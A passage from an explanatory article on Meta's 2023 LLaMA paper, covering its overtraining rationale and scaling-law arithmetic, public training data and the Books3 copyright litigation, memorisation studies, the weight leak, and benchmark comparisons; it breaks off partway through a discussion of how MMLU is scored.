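# The LLaMA paper of 2023: small language models trained longer on public data

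## How LLaMA was built and why its small models were trained for so long

LLaMA is a family of four large language models that Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, introduced in February 2023. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and by repeating that step it can write prose, answer questions or produce computer code. The two main claims of *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) were that small models trained on enough text could match models many times their size, and that publicly available text was enough for this training.

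The paper has 14 authors, five of them marked as equal contributors: Hugo Touvron (the first author), Thibaut Lavril, Gautier Izacard, Edouard Grave and Guillaume Lample. Touvron was also first author of the successor paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), that July. Johnivan (2025) reports in *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* that eleven of the 14 had left Meta by late May 2025 and that Touvron was still there.

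A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so a 7B model has 7 billion parameters. Training text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce text, takes roughly 2 × parameters operations per token. A developer trains a model once but has to run inference every time somebody uses it.

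The LLaMA models are base models, which means Meta trained them only to predict the next token, before any training to follow instructions. The paper reports their results in zero-shot tests (with no worked examples in the prompt) and few-shot tests (with a few).

"Publicly available data" and "open weights" both mean less than they seem to. Publicly available data is text that anyone can obtain, whether or not its owners have licensed its use. Openly licensed data is text that its owners permit anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. LLaMA's training text, mostly web pages with some code, books and reference works, only had to be publicly available. A model has open weights if people can download its parameters, whatever the licence and even if the training data is secret.

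### A borrowed design

Little about the network itself was new. All four models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which layer after layer revises the representation of each token in the light of the tokens before it. The smallest LLaMA has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers; the largest has 80 layers and uses 8,192. To this standard frame Touvron and colleagues added three changes from earlier work:

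- RMSNorm rescales the numbers going into each part of a layer to a steady typical size, which keeps training stable.
- SwiGLU replaces an older function that turned every negative number into zero with a smoother one, in which one set of numbers controls how much of another passes through.
- Rotary embeddings mark a token's place in the text by rotating parts of its representation, so that a comparison between two tokens reflects the distance between them.

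The paper credits GPT-3, OpenAI's 175B model of 2020, for rescaling inputs; Google's PaLM for SwiGLU; and the open model GPT-Neo for rotary embeddings. It reports no training runs with any of these changes removed, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. Rival models already used most of them, so the more distinctive choice was how long to train.

### Chinchilla and the cost of inference

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Before 2022 most developers chose large models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then tested the trade-off by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that when a model's size doubles, the amount of training text should double too. They used this rule to train Chinchilla, a 70B model that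 outperformed GPT-3 and other much larger models.

"Chinchilla-optimal" has since become the name for the split of a fixed training budget between model size and data that gives the lowest error, about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results under a series of perturbations and confirmed the guidance. The exact ratio is less firm than the rule that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, since Bi and colleagues later found that higher-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

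Touvron and colleagues accepted the result but objected that Hoffmann's team had minimised error for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. For a given level of performance, the LLaMA paper argues, "the preferred model is not the fastest to train but the fastest at inference". A larger model may reach that level with less training compute, but a smaller one trained for longer will eventually be cheaper overall. The paper notes that the Chinchilla rule recommends 200B tokens for a 10B model, yet Meta's 7B model was still improving after 1 trillion (1T).

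That practice is now called overtraining, which means training a model on far more tokens per parameter than is Chinchilla-optimal, usually to make it cheaper to run. The extra training is deliberate, despite the name. The four LLaMA models were overtrained to very different degrees.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
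| LLaMA 7B | 6.7B | 1.0T | 149 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0B | 1.0T | 77 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5B | 1.4T | 43 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2B | 1.4T | 21 | 1.1 |

The 65B model is close to Chinchilla-optimal, since it is nearly the size of Chinchilla and was trained with nearly the same ratio of text to parameters. Its performance is therefore not evidence for training on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The evidence for training longer comes from the 7B and 13B models and, more weakly, from the 33B.

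### What the extra training buys

A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, makes it possible to put numbers on the argument. Hoffmann's team used this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

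The constants in Hoffmann's original paper are a poor guide. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then repeated the fit. They attributed the errors to a fitting program that had stopped too early and constants that had been rounded too coarsely. The published formula implies a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts Hoffmann's other two methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. By that standard, LLaMA 7B, at 149, would be at only about twice the recommended ratio. The refit brings the recommended ratio back to around 20.

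With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula becomes:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For LLaMA 7B, with 6.7B parameters and 1.0T tokens, the size penalty is 0.1843 and the data penalty is 0.0850, which gives a predicted loss of 2.0865. At a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need about 15.3B parameters and about 306B tokens to reach the same predicted loss. Long training therefore lets the 7B model match the predicted loss of a model more than twice its size.

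At 6 operations per parameter per token, the 7B model takes about 4.02 × 10^22 operations to train and the 15.3B model about 2.81 × 10^22, so the smaller model needs 43% more training compute, an extra 1.21 × 10^22 operations. It then uses 13.4 billion operations to produce each token instead of 30.6 billion, a saving of roughly 17.2 billion. After about 0.70T generated tokens, these savings exceed the extra training compute, and the smaller model has used less compute overall.

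Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens a day. At two billion a day, a model would reach the break-even point of 0.7T tokens in just under a year. Users who download the model's parameters save from the first token, because Meta has already paid for the training.

However, if Meta had used the 7B model's training compute at 20 tokens per parameter, it could have trained a model of about 18B parameters with a predicted loss near 2.070, slightly better than the 7B model's 2.0865. Extra text can also make up for missing parameters only up to a point. On this formula, the size penalty of a 6.7B model stays at 0.1843 however much text it is trained on, and a Chinchilla-optimal model of about 44B parameters reaches the same loss that the small model would need infinite data to reach.

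These figures are illustrative, because the constants describe DeepMind's models and text, and Meta used different ones. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of speed. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that response times for models of the same size can differ by up to 3.5 times, depending on the models' shape. Layers have to run one after another, so a deep, narrow network is slower than a shallow, wide one. In their measurements, one 1B model was slower than a 14B model. LLaMA's argument from parameter counts therefore works best when comparing models of similar design.

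### Later tests of overtraining

The Chinchilla experiments mostly used fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so in 2023 it was unclear how far the gains from longer training would go. Some researchers suspected that below a critical size, a small model could never catch up with a Chinchilla-optimal one, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. They measured loss, as well as accuracy on a broad set of tasks, from world knowledge to reading comprehension.

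The 150-million-parameter model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger models, which were trained on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, showed no plateau either. Each further reduction in loss took exponentially more text. Accuracy rose as loss fell, which matters because people deploy models for their accuracy.

The same experiments suggest that the worked example overstates the benefit of longer training. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their runs below 100 tokens per parameter, it overstated the benefit of extra text at much higher ratios. LLaMA 7B, at 149 tokens per parameter, is only a little outside the usual range, so the overstatement there is probably modest. If the 7B model really matched a 13B model trained on 260B tokens, rather than a 15.3B one, it would still save compute overall, but only after processing about 1.6T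 tokens in use instead of 0.7T.

Their calculations show that the best model size and amount of training text depend on expected use. For a model with the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal 7B and only 100 billion tokens of expected use, the best choice is barely different, at 6B parameters and 1.18 times the training text. For the quality of a 30B model and 10 trillion tokens of use, it is 13.6B parameters and 2.84 times the text, which saves 28% of total compute. (These figures use the original Chinchilla constants, so the percentages may be unreliable.) Bian and colleagues raise the practical objection that this method requires a developer to know, before training, how many tokens the model will process in its lifetime. Developers often start from the memory of the device the model has to run on and then train for as long as they can.

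Meta later went much further in the same direction. It trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on 15T tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. That is more than twelve times the ratio for LLaMA 7B and over ninety times the ratio in the Chinchilla rule.

A newer argument for overtraining is based on how people now use models. On hard problems, it often helps to let a model try many times and keep a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 5% of the time has about a 75% chance of finding the answer within 27 attempts. A small model can make more attempts than a large one with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula. They fitted the result to 106 checkpoints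 (saved copies of models) with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

With training and inference budgets both fixed, the best choice shifted to heavily overtrained models. The best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter succeeded on 49.9% of items, against 27.3% for a Chinchilla-optimal model of 455 million. Some of the other margins were small. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14% and the Chinchilla-optimal one 0.07%. The measure also counts a success if any attempt is right, which is most useful when there is a way to pick out the correct answer, such as a test suite for code. Every model in the study had under 1B parameters, so the recommendation for larger ones is an extrapolation.

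The most serious objection to training small models for so long is that it can make them perform worse after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples that teaches a model to follow instructions or do a particular task. Most users meet a model only after this step. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an openly documented 1B model, saved at different points in its training. The base model kept improving as it saw more text, but after instruction training, the copy from 3T tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the copy from 2.3T, falling to about the level of one from 1.5T.

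Their explanation is that long training makes a model's parameters more fragile. They trained much smaller models on 4B to 128B tokens and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Past some point, the growing fragility outweighs the gains from more text. Fine-tuning with smaller adjustments delays that point but also limits how much the model can learn.

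This is unlikely to affect the 2023 models. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2.5T tokens, or some 2,500 per parameter, but Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7B models trained on up to 3T. LLaMA 7B was trained on 1.0T. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15T, far beyond the range they tested at that size, so whether the effect occurs there is an open question.

Roberts and colleagues tested the objection by fine-tuning their own models on three question-answering tasks. The best amount of training fell somewhat, as Springer's results would suggest, but stayed well above the Chinchilla recommendation. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% after one form of fine-tuning, against 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-optimal one. The two findings are compatible because Springer's team compared a model with a longer-trained copy of itself, while Roberts's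 team compared small models with larger ones at equal compute. A small model's last trillion training tokens can make it somewhat worse after fine-tuning and still leave it better than a larger model given the same compute.

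## The public training data and the release of the weights

Training for longer takes more text, and Meta's two largest models needed 1.4T tokens. Touvron and colleagues drew on seven sources, most of which other developers had already used, and kept to data that was "publicly available, and compatible with open sourcing". They wrote that most existing models were trained on text that outsiders could not obtain or even identify, such as a source documented only as "Books – 2TB".

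| Source | Share of training text | Passes in the 1.4T-token runs | Licence of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 67% | 1.10 | No licence filter |
| C4 (web pages) | 15% | 1.06 | No licence filter |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 0.64 | Apache, BSD and MIT only |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | Open |
| Project Gutenberg and Books3 (books) | 4.5% | 2.23 | Public-domain and copyrighted books |
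| arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.5% | 1.06 | Varies by paper |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2% | 1.03 | Open |

### From web page to token

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that collects copies of web pages and gives them away. Meta's team took five of its snapshots, from 2017 to 2020, and ran them through an existing cleaning program called CCNet, which deletes repeated lines, drops pages that are not in English, and scores the rest with a simple language model based on short runs of words. The team then trained a classifier on two sets of pages, one cited as references in Wikipedia and one picked at random, and discarded every page that the classifier did not label as a reference. The remaining web text therefore leans towards pages like those Wikipedia's editors cite. The paper gives no results for a model trained without this filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

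C4, an older public dataset also drawn from Common Crawl, brings the share of web pages in the training data to 82%. Its makers judged quality mostly by rules of thumb, such as whether a page has punctuation and how many sentences it contains. Meta added C4 because models in early experiments performed better when trained on a mix of web text cleaned in different ways.

The team prepared each of the smaller sources differently. For code, it removed exact duplicate files and files with suspicious line lengths or too few letters and digits. It used Wikipedia text from the summer of 2022 in 20 languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic script. It dropped any book that overlapped another by more than 90%. It removed the bibliographies and everything before the first section from scientific papers, and sorted Stack Exchange answers from highest to lowest score. The tokeniser, which cuts text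 into tokens, splits every number into single digits.

Each source's share of the training data isn't proportional to its size. Meta trained the 33B and 65B models on the small Wikipedia and book collections a little more than twice each, but left about a third of the code unused. The 7B and 13B models trained on 1.0T tokens in the same proportions, which meant about 1.75 passes over Wikipedia and 1.6 over the books.

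### How much of it was open

"Publicly available" was a fair description in February 2023, when anyone could have downloaded all seven sources. "Compatible with open sourcing" is harder to defend, because Meta checked licences only for the code. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange carry open licences anyway, and together with the code they make up 11% of the training text. Even if every book and scientific paper had been openly licensed, the total would have been 18%.

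The other 82% came from web pages, most of which their owners have not licensed. Using C4 does not avoid this problem. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that an open licence on a collection does not extend to the documents inside it.

A weaker reading of the claim is that Meta meant only that others could gather the same text and repeat the work. But Meta did not publish its cleaned dataset, and one of the sources, Books3, soon became difficult to use. Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent, a method of sharing files directly between users' computers. It was part of a larger public dataset called the Pile, which later drew copyright takedown notices.

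### Books3 in court

The main legal test so far is *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the United States District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in his account of the facts that Meta trained both LLaMA and Llama 2 on Books3, and that none of the models' other training sources contained the disputed books.

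Meta also used larger pirate collections, but mainly for later models. In October 2022 it downloaded one called LibGen to find out whether such books were worth having, and it also tried to license books from publishers. In spring 2023, after LLaMA's release, it gave up on licensing and decided to train on LibGen instead.

Meta's defence was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors:

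- On the purpose of the copying, Chhabria sided with Meta. People read novels for entertainment or education, whereas a language model edits emails, translates and writes code, so the use was "highly transformative".
- On the nature of the works, he sided with the authors, since their books are highly expressive and a model learns from exactly that expression. He gave this little weight.
- On the amount copied, he sided with Meta even though it had copied whole books, because a whole book trains a model better than half of one.
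- On harm to the market for the books, which he called the most important factor, he sided with Meta because the authors had brought no useful evidence.

The last point decided the case. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert had got it to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected that as circular, since every fair use deprives somebody of a fee for that use. He thought the authors could have won by arguing that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing books, but they had barely raised the argument.

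The ruling is a narrow win for Meta. It binds only the thirteen authors and does not establish that Meta's use of Books3 was lawful in general. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances".

Another judge in the same district, William Alsup, had ruled two days earlier in a case against Anthropic. He also found training to be fair use, but according to Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the decisions, he did not extend that finding to building a general library of pirated books. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of the training they were intended for. The two judges therefore disagree on whether the source of the books matters in itself.

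The remaining dispute in *Kadrey* is about torrents. Torrent software usually uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it, and the authors say that Meta distributed their books this way when it fetched LibGen and a later collection, Anna's Archive. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta answered that any uploading was an inherent part of the download and so shares its fair-use purpose. On 11 September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over the command histories of the servers it had used, which may show how it set up the software.

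The authors also wanted an early appeal on whether pirating a book for training is infringement even when the training is fair use. Chhabria refused in July 2026. Williams reports in *AI Litigation Tracker* that he considered the question difficult but expected a final judgment soon. The first trial over Meta's book piracy will be in a related suit by Entrepreneur Media, which he has set for 3 May 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3*, 2026). At the end of October he took on three more authors' suits (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta*, 2026).

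### What the models memorised

The finding that Llama could barely recite the authors' books rested partly on extra training that Meta had given its models to stop them doing so. The LLaMA paper describes no such step for the 2023 base models. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested those directly, along with other open-weight models, on 200 books from Books3. (The *Kadrey* ruling lists one of the co-authors, Mark Lemley, among Meta's lawyers. The findings help both sides.)

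They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters along and did it again, to the end of the book. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gave every correct token in a 50-token passage a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), so even a probability of 1% is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text. As a check, the team ran Llama models on books published after the models were trained. The only passages above the team's 0.1% cut-off were copyright notices and popular quotations.

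The table shows the share of each book that lies inside a passage the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Kadrey, and *Harry Potter* refers to the first book of the series.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| LLaMA 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
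| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable from LLaMA 65B, even at the 0.1% cut-off. Famous books were the exception, probably because many other pages quote them. Smaller models generally memorised less, but the 33B model was the most likely of the four LLaMAs to reproduce one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, with a probability of about 35%.

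These results support Chhabria's finding about Kadrey's own book, but Meta could not rely on them against every author. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model holding a substantial part of a book could count as a copy of it. Every download of the weights might then count as distribution, a risk that a company avoids if it keeps its model on its own servers. Courts have not accepted this argument so far. The results also make a class action harder to bring, since whether a model has copied a book has to be settled book by book.

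### Two attempts to do it again

Meta said the training data was public, so other people should have been able to rebuild it. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt that began within weeks of the LLaMA paper and produced an open dataset of 1.2T tokens. The team had to guess at many details because the LLaMA paper gives each source only about a paragraph, and does not identify the five web snapshots or give details of the classifier trained on Wikipedia's references.

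The team chose snapshots from 2019 to 2023, several of them later than any Meta used. It trained its own classifier on 300,000 pages that Wikipedia cites and set the threshold to leave about as much web text as Meta had. It included Books3 at first, then took it down over copyright.

A 7B model trained on 1T tokens of this text scored 4.1 points below LLaMA 7B on HELM, a broad set of language tests. Weber and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Their dataset probably differed from Meta's in ways they could not see. They also trained on Summit, a US government supercomputer whose older chips required a less stable number format and a learning rate of 1.2 × 10^-4, compared with Meta's 3.0 × 10^-4.

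Because both things changed at once, the experiment can't show how much each one lowered the scores. The model scored lower than LLaMA only on tests that compare the probabilities of given answers, and roughly matched LLaMA where it had to write the answer itself. This pattern makes it unlikely that the data lacked an essential ingredient, but the published recipe was still not complete enough for anyone to be sure of repeating the result.

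The Common Pile tests the stronger claim that a model this good can be trained without unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues collected about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, excluding anything whose licence forbids commercial use. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may apply only to a single photograph on the page. They left out sources they suspected of "license laundering", where someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant.

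Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T are 7B models trained on 1T and 2T tokens. The 1T version was trained on as many tokens as LLaMA 7B and performed about as well overall. It did better on tests of academic knowledge and coding, and clearly worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. This fits the training data, which is rich in research papers, government documents and code but has little ordinary web text.

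Differences other than licensing also affect the comparison. Kandpal's team could draw on two more years of experience with data filtering, and its collection includes some datasets made for tasks such as question answering, which may help on similar tests. The comparison still shows that by 2025 a developer could match LLaMA 7B without Books3 or unlicensed web pages. No one has shown the same for a model the size of LLaMA 65B trained on 1.4T tokens without those sources.

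### What Meta released

Meta published the code for running LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under the GPL, an open-source licence. To get the weights, the parameters the code needs to run the model, researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply to Meta, which decided case by case. The weights' licence prohibited commercial use.

This arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March someone uploaded the weights as a torrent, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Another user proposed adding the link to Meta's documentation. On 6 March Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. On 20 March it sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Both sites complied, but by then the files had spread too widely to recall.

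Much of LLaMA's influence came from what people did with the weights that month. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which compresses the parameters so that the smaller models run on an ordinary laptop. A group at Stanford fine-tuned the 7B model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, behaved much like that OpenAI model and cost less than $600 to make. Open weights also let outsiders examine a model in ways its owner may not welcome. For example, Cooper's measurements depend on the probability of every token, which companies that sell access to a model seldom reveal in full.

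The case against release is that nobody can supervise or withdraw a model once its weights are released. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. They warned of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In one of their examples, LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

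The example is fair, though limited, because a base model isn't trained to refuse requests. A human fraudster could write such a note in a few minutes, so the danger is the number of notes a model can produce rather than any new ability. Releasing the weights adds to this danger, because a company can cut off a spammer when the model runs on its own servers. The senators cited what the model could do, not harm it had already caused.

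### What Meta called open source

The dispute over the word "open" sharpened with Llama 2 in July 2023. Meta let anyone download it, allowed most commercial use and called it open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, objected because an open-source licence may not discriminate between users or purposes. Llama 2's licence prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. "Open weights" is an accurate description of Llama 2. The first LLaMA was less open still, because people had to apply for the weights and could not use them commercially.

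Meta kept roughly these terms through Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, the last models in the series. By then it had dropped its 2023 commitment to train only on public data. Llama 4's training data included licensed text, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people's conversations with Meta's assistant, much of which no outside group could collect.

In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its chatbots with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release. It returned to open weights that August with Muse Glimmer.

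## How LLaMA scored against GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM

The open weights let outsiders check Meta's test scores, which were the main evidence for the paper's claims. Touvron and colleagues reported results on 20 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions with known answers. Some tests gave the model no examples of the task (zero-shot), and others gave it 1 to 64 (few-shot).

For open questions the models wrote an answer, which had to match a listed one apart from details such as capital letters and articles. On multiple-choice tests, the team calculated how probable the model found each option as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as its choice. A long option tends to have a low probability simply because it has more tokens, so on most of these tests the team adjusted for the number of characters. On two of them, BoolQ and OpenBookQA, it used a ratio instead:

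score = P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

The lower term is the option's probability after the bare word "Answer:", so an option gets no credit for being a common phrase.

GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM were not public, so the LLaMA team copied their scores from published papers and read some of PaLM's code results off charts. The comparisons therefore depend on the other laboratories having run the tests in the same way.

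All of these scores date from 2023. By late 2024, the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, had passed the estimated level of human experts (89.8%), and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes the test as saturated.

The table gives the main results in per cent. A dash means the LLaMA paper has no score.

| Test | LLaMA 13B | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA 65B | Chinchilla 70B | PaLM 540B |
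|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 78.1 | 60.5 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.1 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest ending) | 79.2 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 73.0 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 81.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 74.8 | 68.8 | 78.9 | – | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 52.7 | 51.4 | 56.0 | – | 53.0 |
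| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 56.4 | 57.6 | 60.2 | – | 53.4 |
| NaturalQuestions (Google queries), 64 examples | 31.9 | 29.9 | 39.9 | 35.5 | 39.6 |
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 64.0 | – | 73.0 | 64.6 | – |
| RACE-high (reading exams) | 47.2 | 45.5 | 51.6 | – | 49.1 |
| MMLU, 5 examples | 46.9 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 17.8 | – | 50.9 | – | 56.5 |
| HumanEval (Python code), one attempt | 15.8 | – | 23.7 | – | 26.2 |

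### The two headline claims

The first claim is that LLaMA 13B beats GPT-3, a larger model, on most benchmarks, and the results support it. Of the seven common-sense tests with scores for both models, LLaMA 13B scores higher on five and lower on PIQA and OpenBookQA. It also scores higher on NaturalQuestions, RACE and MMLU.

Several of the margins between LLaMA and GPT-3 are too small to mean much. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, so a score near 79% has a standard error (typical chance variation) of about 0.4 points, and LLaMA leads by 0.3. On the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, the standard error is about 1.5 points and LLaMA leads by 1.3. GPT-3's lead on PIQA is similarly small. LLaMA's clear wins are on BoolQ, by 17.6 points, and ARC-Easy, by 6.0. GPT-3 was also easier to beat because it predates the Chinchilla result.

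LLaMA 7B beats GPT-3 on RACE but scores 35.1 on MMLU, well behind GPT-3. Meta trained the 7B and 13B models on the same amount of text, yet the larger one scores 11.8 points higher on MMLU and only 3.1 points higher on HellaSwag. Extra parameters seem to matter more for academic knowledge than for common sense.

The second claim, that LLaMA 65B is "competitive" with Chinchilla and PaLM-540B, is fair, but the results are uneven. LLaMA beats Chinchilla on every common-sense test they share and on both sets of factual questions, but trails it by 4.1 points on MMLU. Since the two models are close in size and in text per parameter, these results are good evidence that public data was enough for most of these tests.

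PaLM-540B has more than eight times as many parameters as LLaMA-65B. It leads by 5.9 points on MMLU, 5.6 on GSM8K and 2.5 on HumanEval, a coding test where 2.5 points is about four of the 164 problems. LLaMA leads on HumanEval by 79.3 to 76.2 when each model gets 100 attempts per problem. It also leads narrowly on MBPP, another coding test, by 37.7 to 36.8.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

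In Touvron and colleagues' table, LLaMA 65B beats Chinchilla on every common-sense test, including BoolQ, where it leads by 85.3 to 83.7. Their text understates this result by listing BoolQ as an exception.

"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" overstates LLaMA 65B's math performance by saying that it outperforms Minerva-62B on GSM8K. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on 38.5B tokens of mathematical text, so beating it would be impressive for a general model. But Minerva leads by 52.4 to 50.9 when each model gives a single answer per problem. LLaMA leads, by 69.7 to 68.5, only with majority voting, where each model writes many solutions and the most common final answer counts. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Minerva leads by 27.6 to 10.6 without voting.

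The paper also claims that LLaMA 65B beats PaLM-62B at code even when PaLM is trained for longer. This is true on MBPP, but on HumanEval the longer-trained PaLM ties with LLaMA at 23.7. The paper also gives two MMLU scores for the ordinary PaLM-62B, 53.7 in one table and 55.1 in another. None of these slips changes the overall comparison, though the claim about Minerva needed the qualification.

### Why LLaMA trailed on MMLU

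Touvron and colleagues suggest that LLaMA was trained on too few books. Its books and scientific papers came to 177 GB, while Gopher (an older 280B model from DeepMind), Chinchilla and PaLM were trained on up to 2 TB of books. They add that the difference in books might also explain why Gopher beats GPT-3 by 16 points on MMLU but only matches it on other tests.

The scores by subject are fairly consistent with LLaMA having seen too few books in training. Compared with Chinchilla, LLaMA 65B is 14.0 points behind in professional medicine, 12.6 in anatomy and 17.7 in high school chemistry, all subjects that people learn from textbooks. It is 11.1 points ahead in formal logic and 8.0 ahead in machine learning. Subjects average only about 245 questions, so individual gaps are noisy. The paper doesn't report training the same model with more books, which would test the explanation directly.

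A shortage of books in the training data may not explain the whole gap. After the team briefly fine-tuned the 65B model to follow instructions, the resulting model, LLaMA-I, scored 68.9 on MMLU, above Chinchilla's 67.5. Such brief fine-tuning is unlikely to have added much medical knowledge, and probably made the model better at applying knowledge it had from pretraining to exam questions. The comparison favors LLaMA because Chinchilla was not tuned in this way, yet LLaMA-I still trails it by 4.8 points in professional medicine and 13.3 in high school chemistry, so missing knowledge could plausibly explain some of the gap.

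LLaMA-I also scored well below the best result of the time, 77.4 by OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The gap looked smaller on reasoning tests, where *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (2023), an outside comparison, placed the untuned LLaMA 65B close to code-davinci-002.

### One exam, three scores

Later in 2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, seemed to contradict Meta's MMLU result. It gave LLaMA 65B a score of 48.8 instead of 63.4 and ranked it below Falcon-40B, a newer model. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA.

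Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explained that three commonly used programs scored the same exam, MMLU, differently. One question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer, option A, is through transporter proteins called GLUT4, and option C is "via hexokinase".

- The exam's original program compares the probabilities of four possible next tokens, the letters A, B, C and D. The model gets the point if A is the most probable of the four, even if it would rather have continued with some other word.
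- Stanford's HELM makes the model write its answer. The model gets the point only if it actually produces the letter A.
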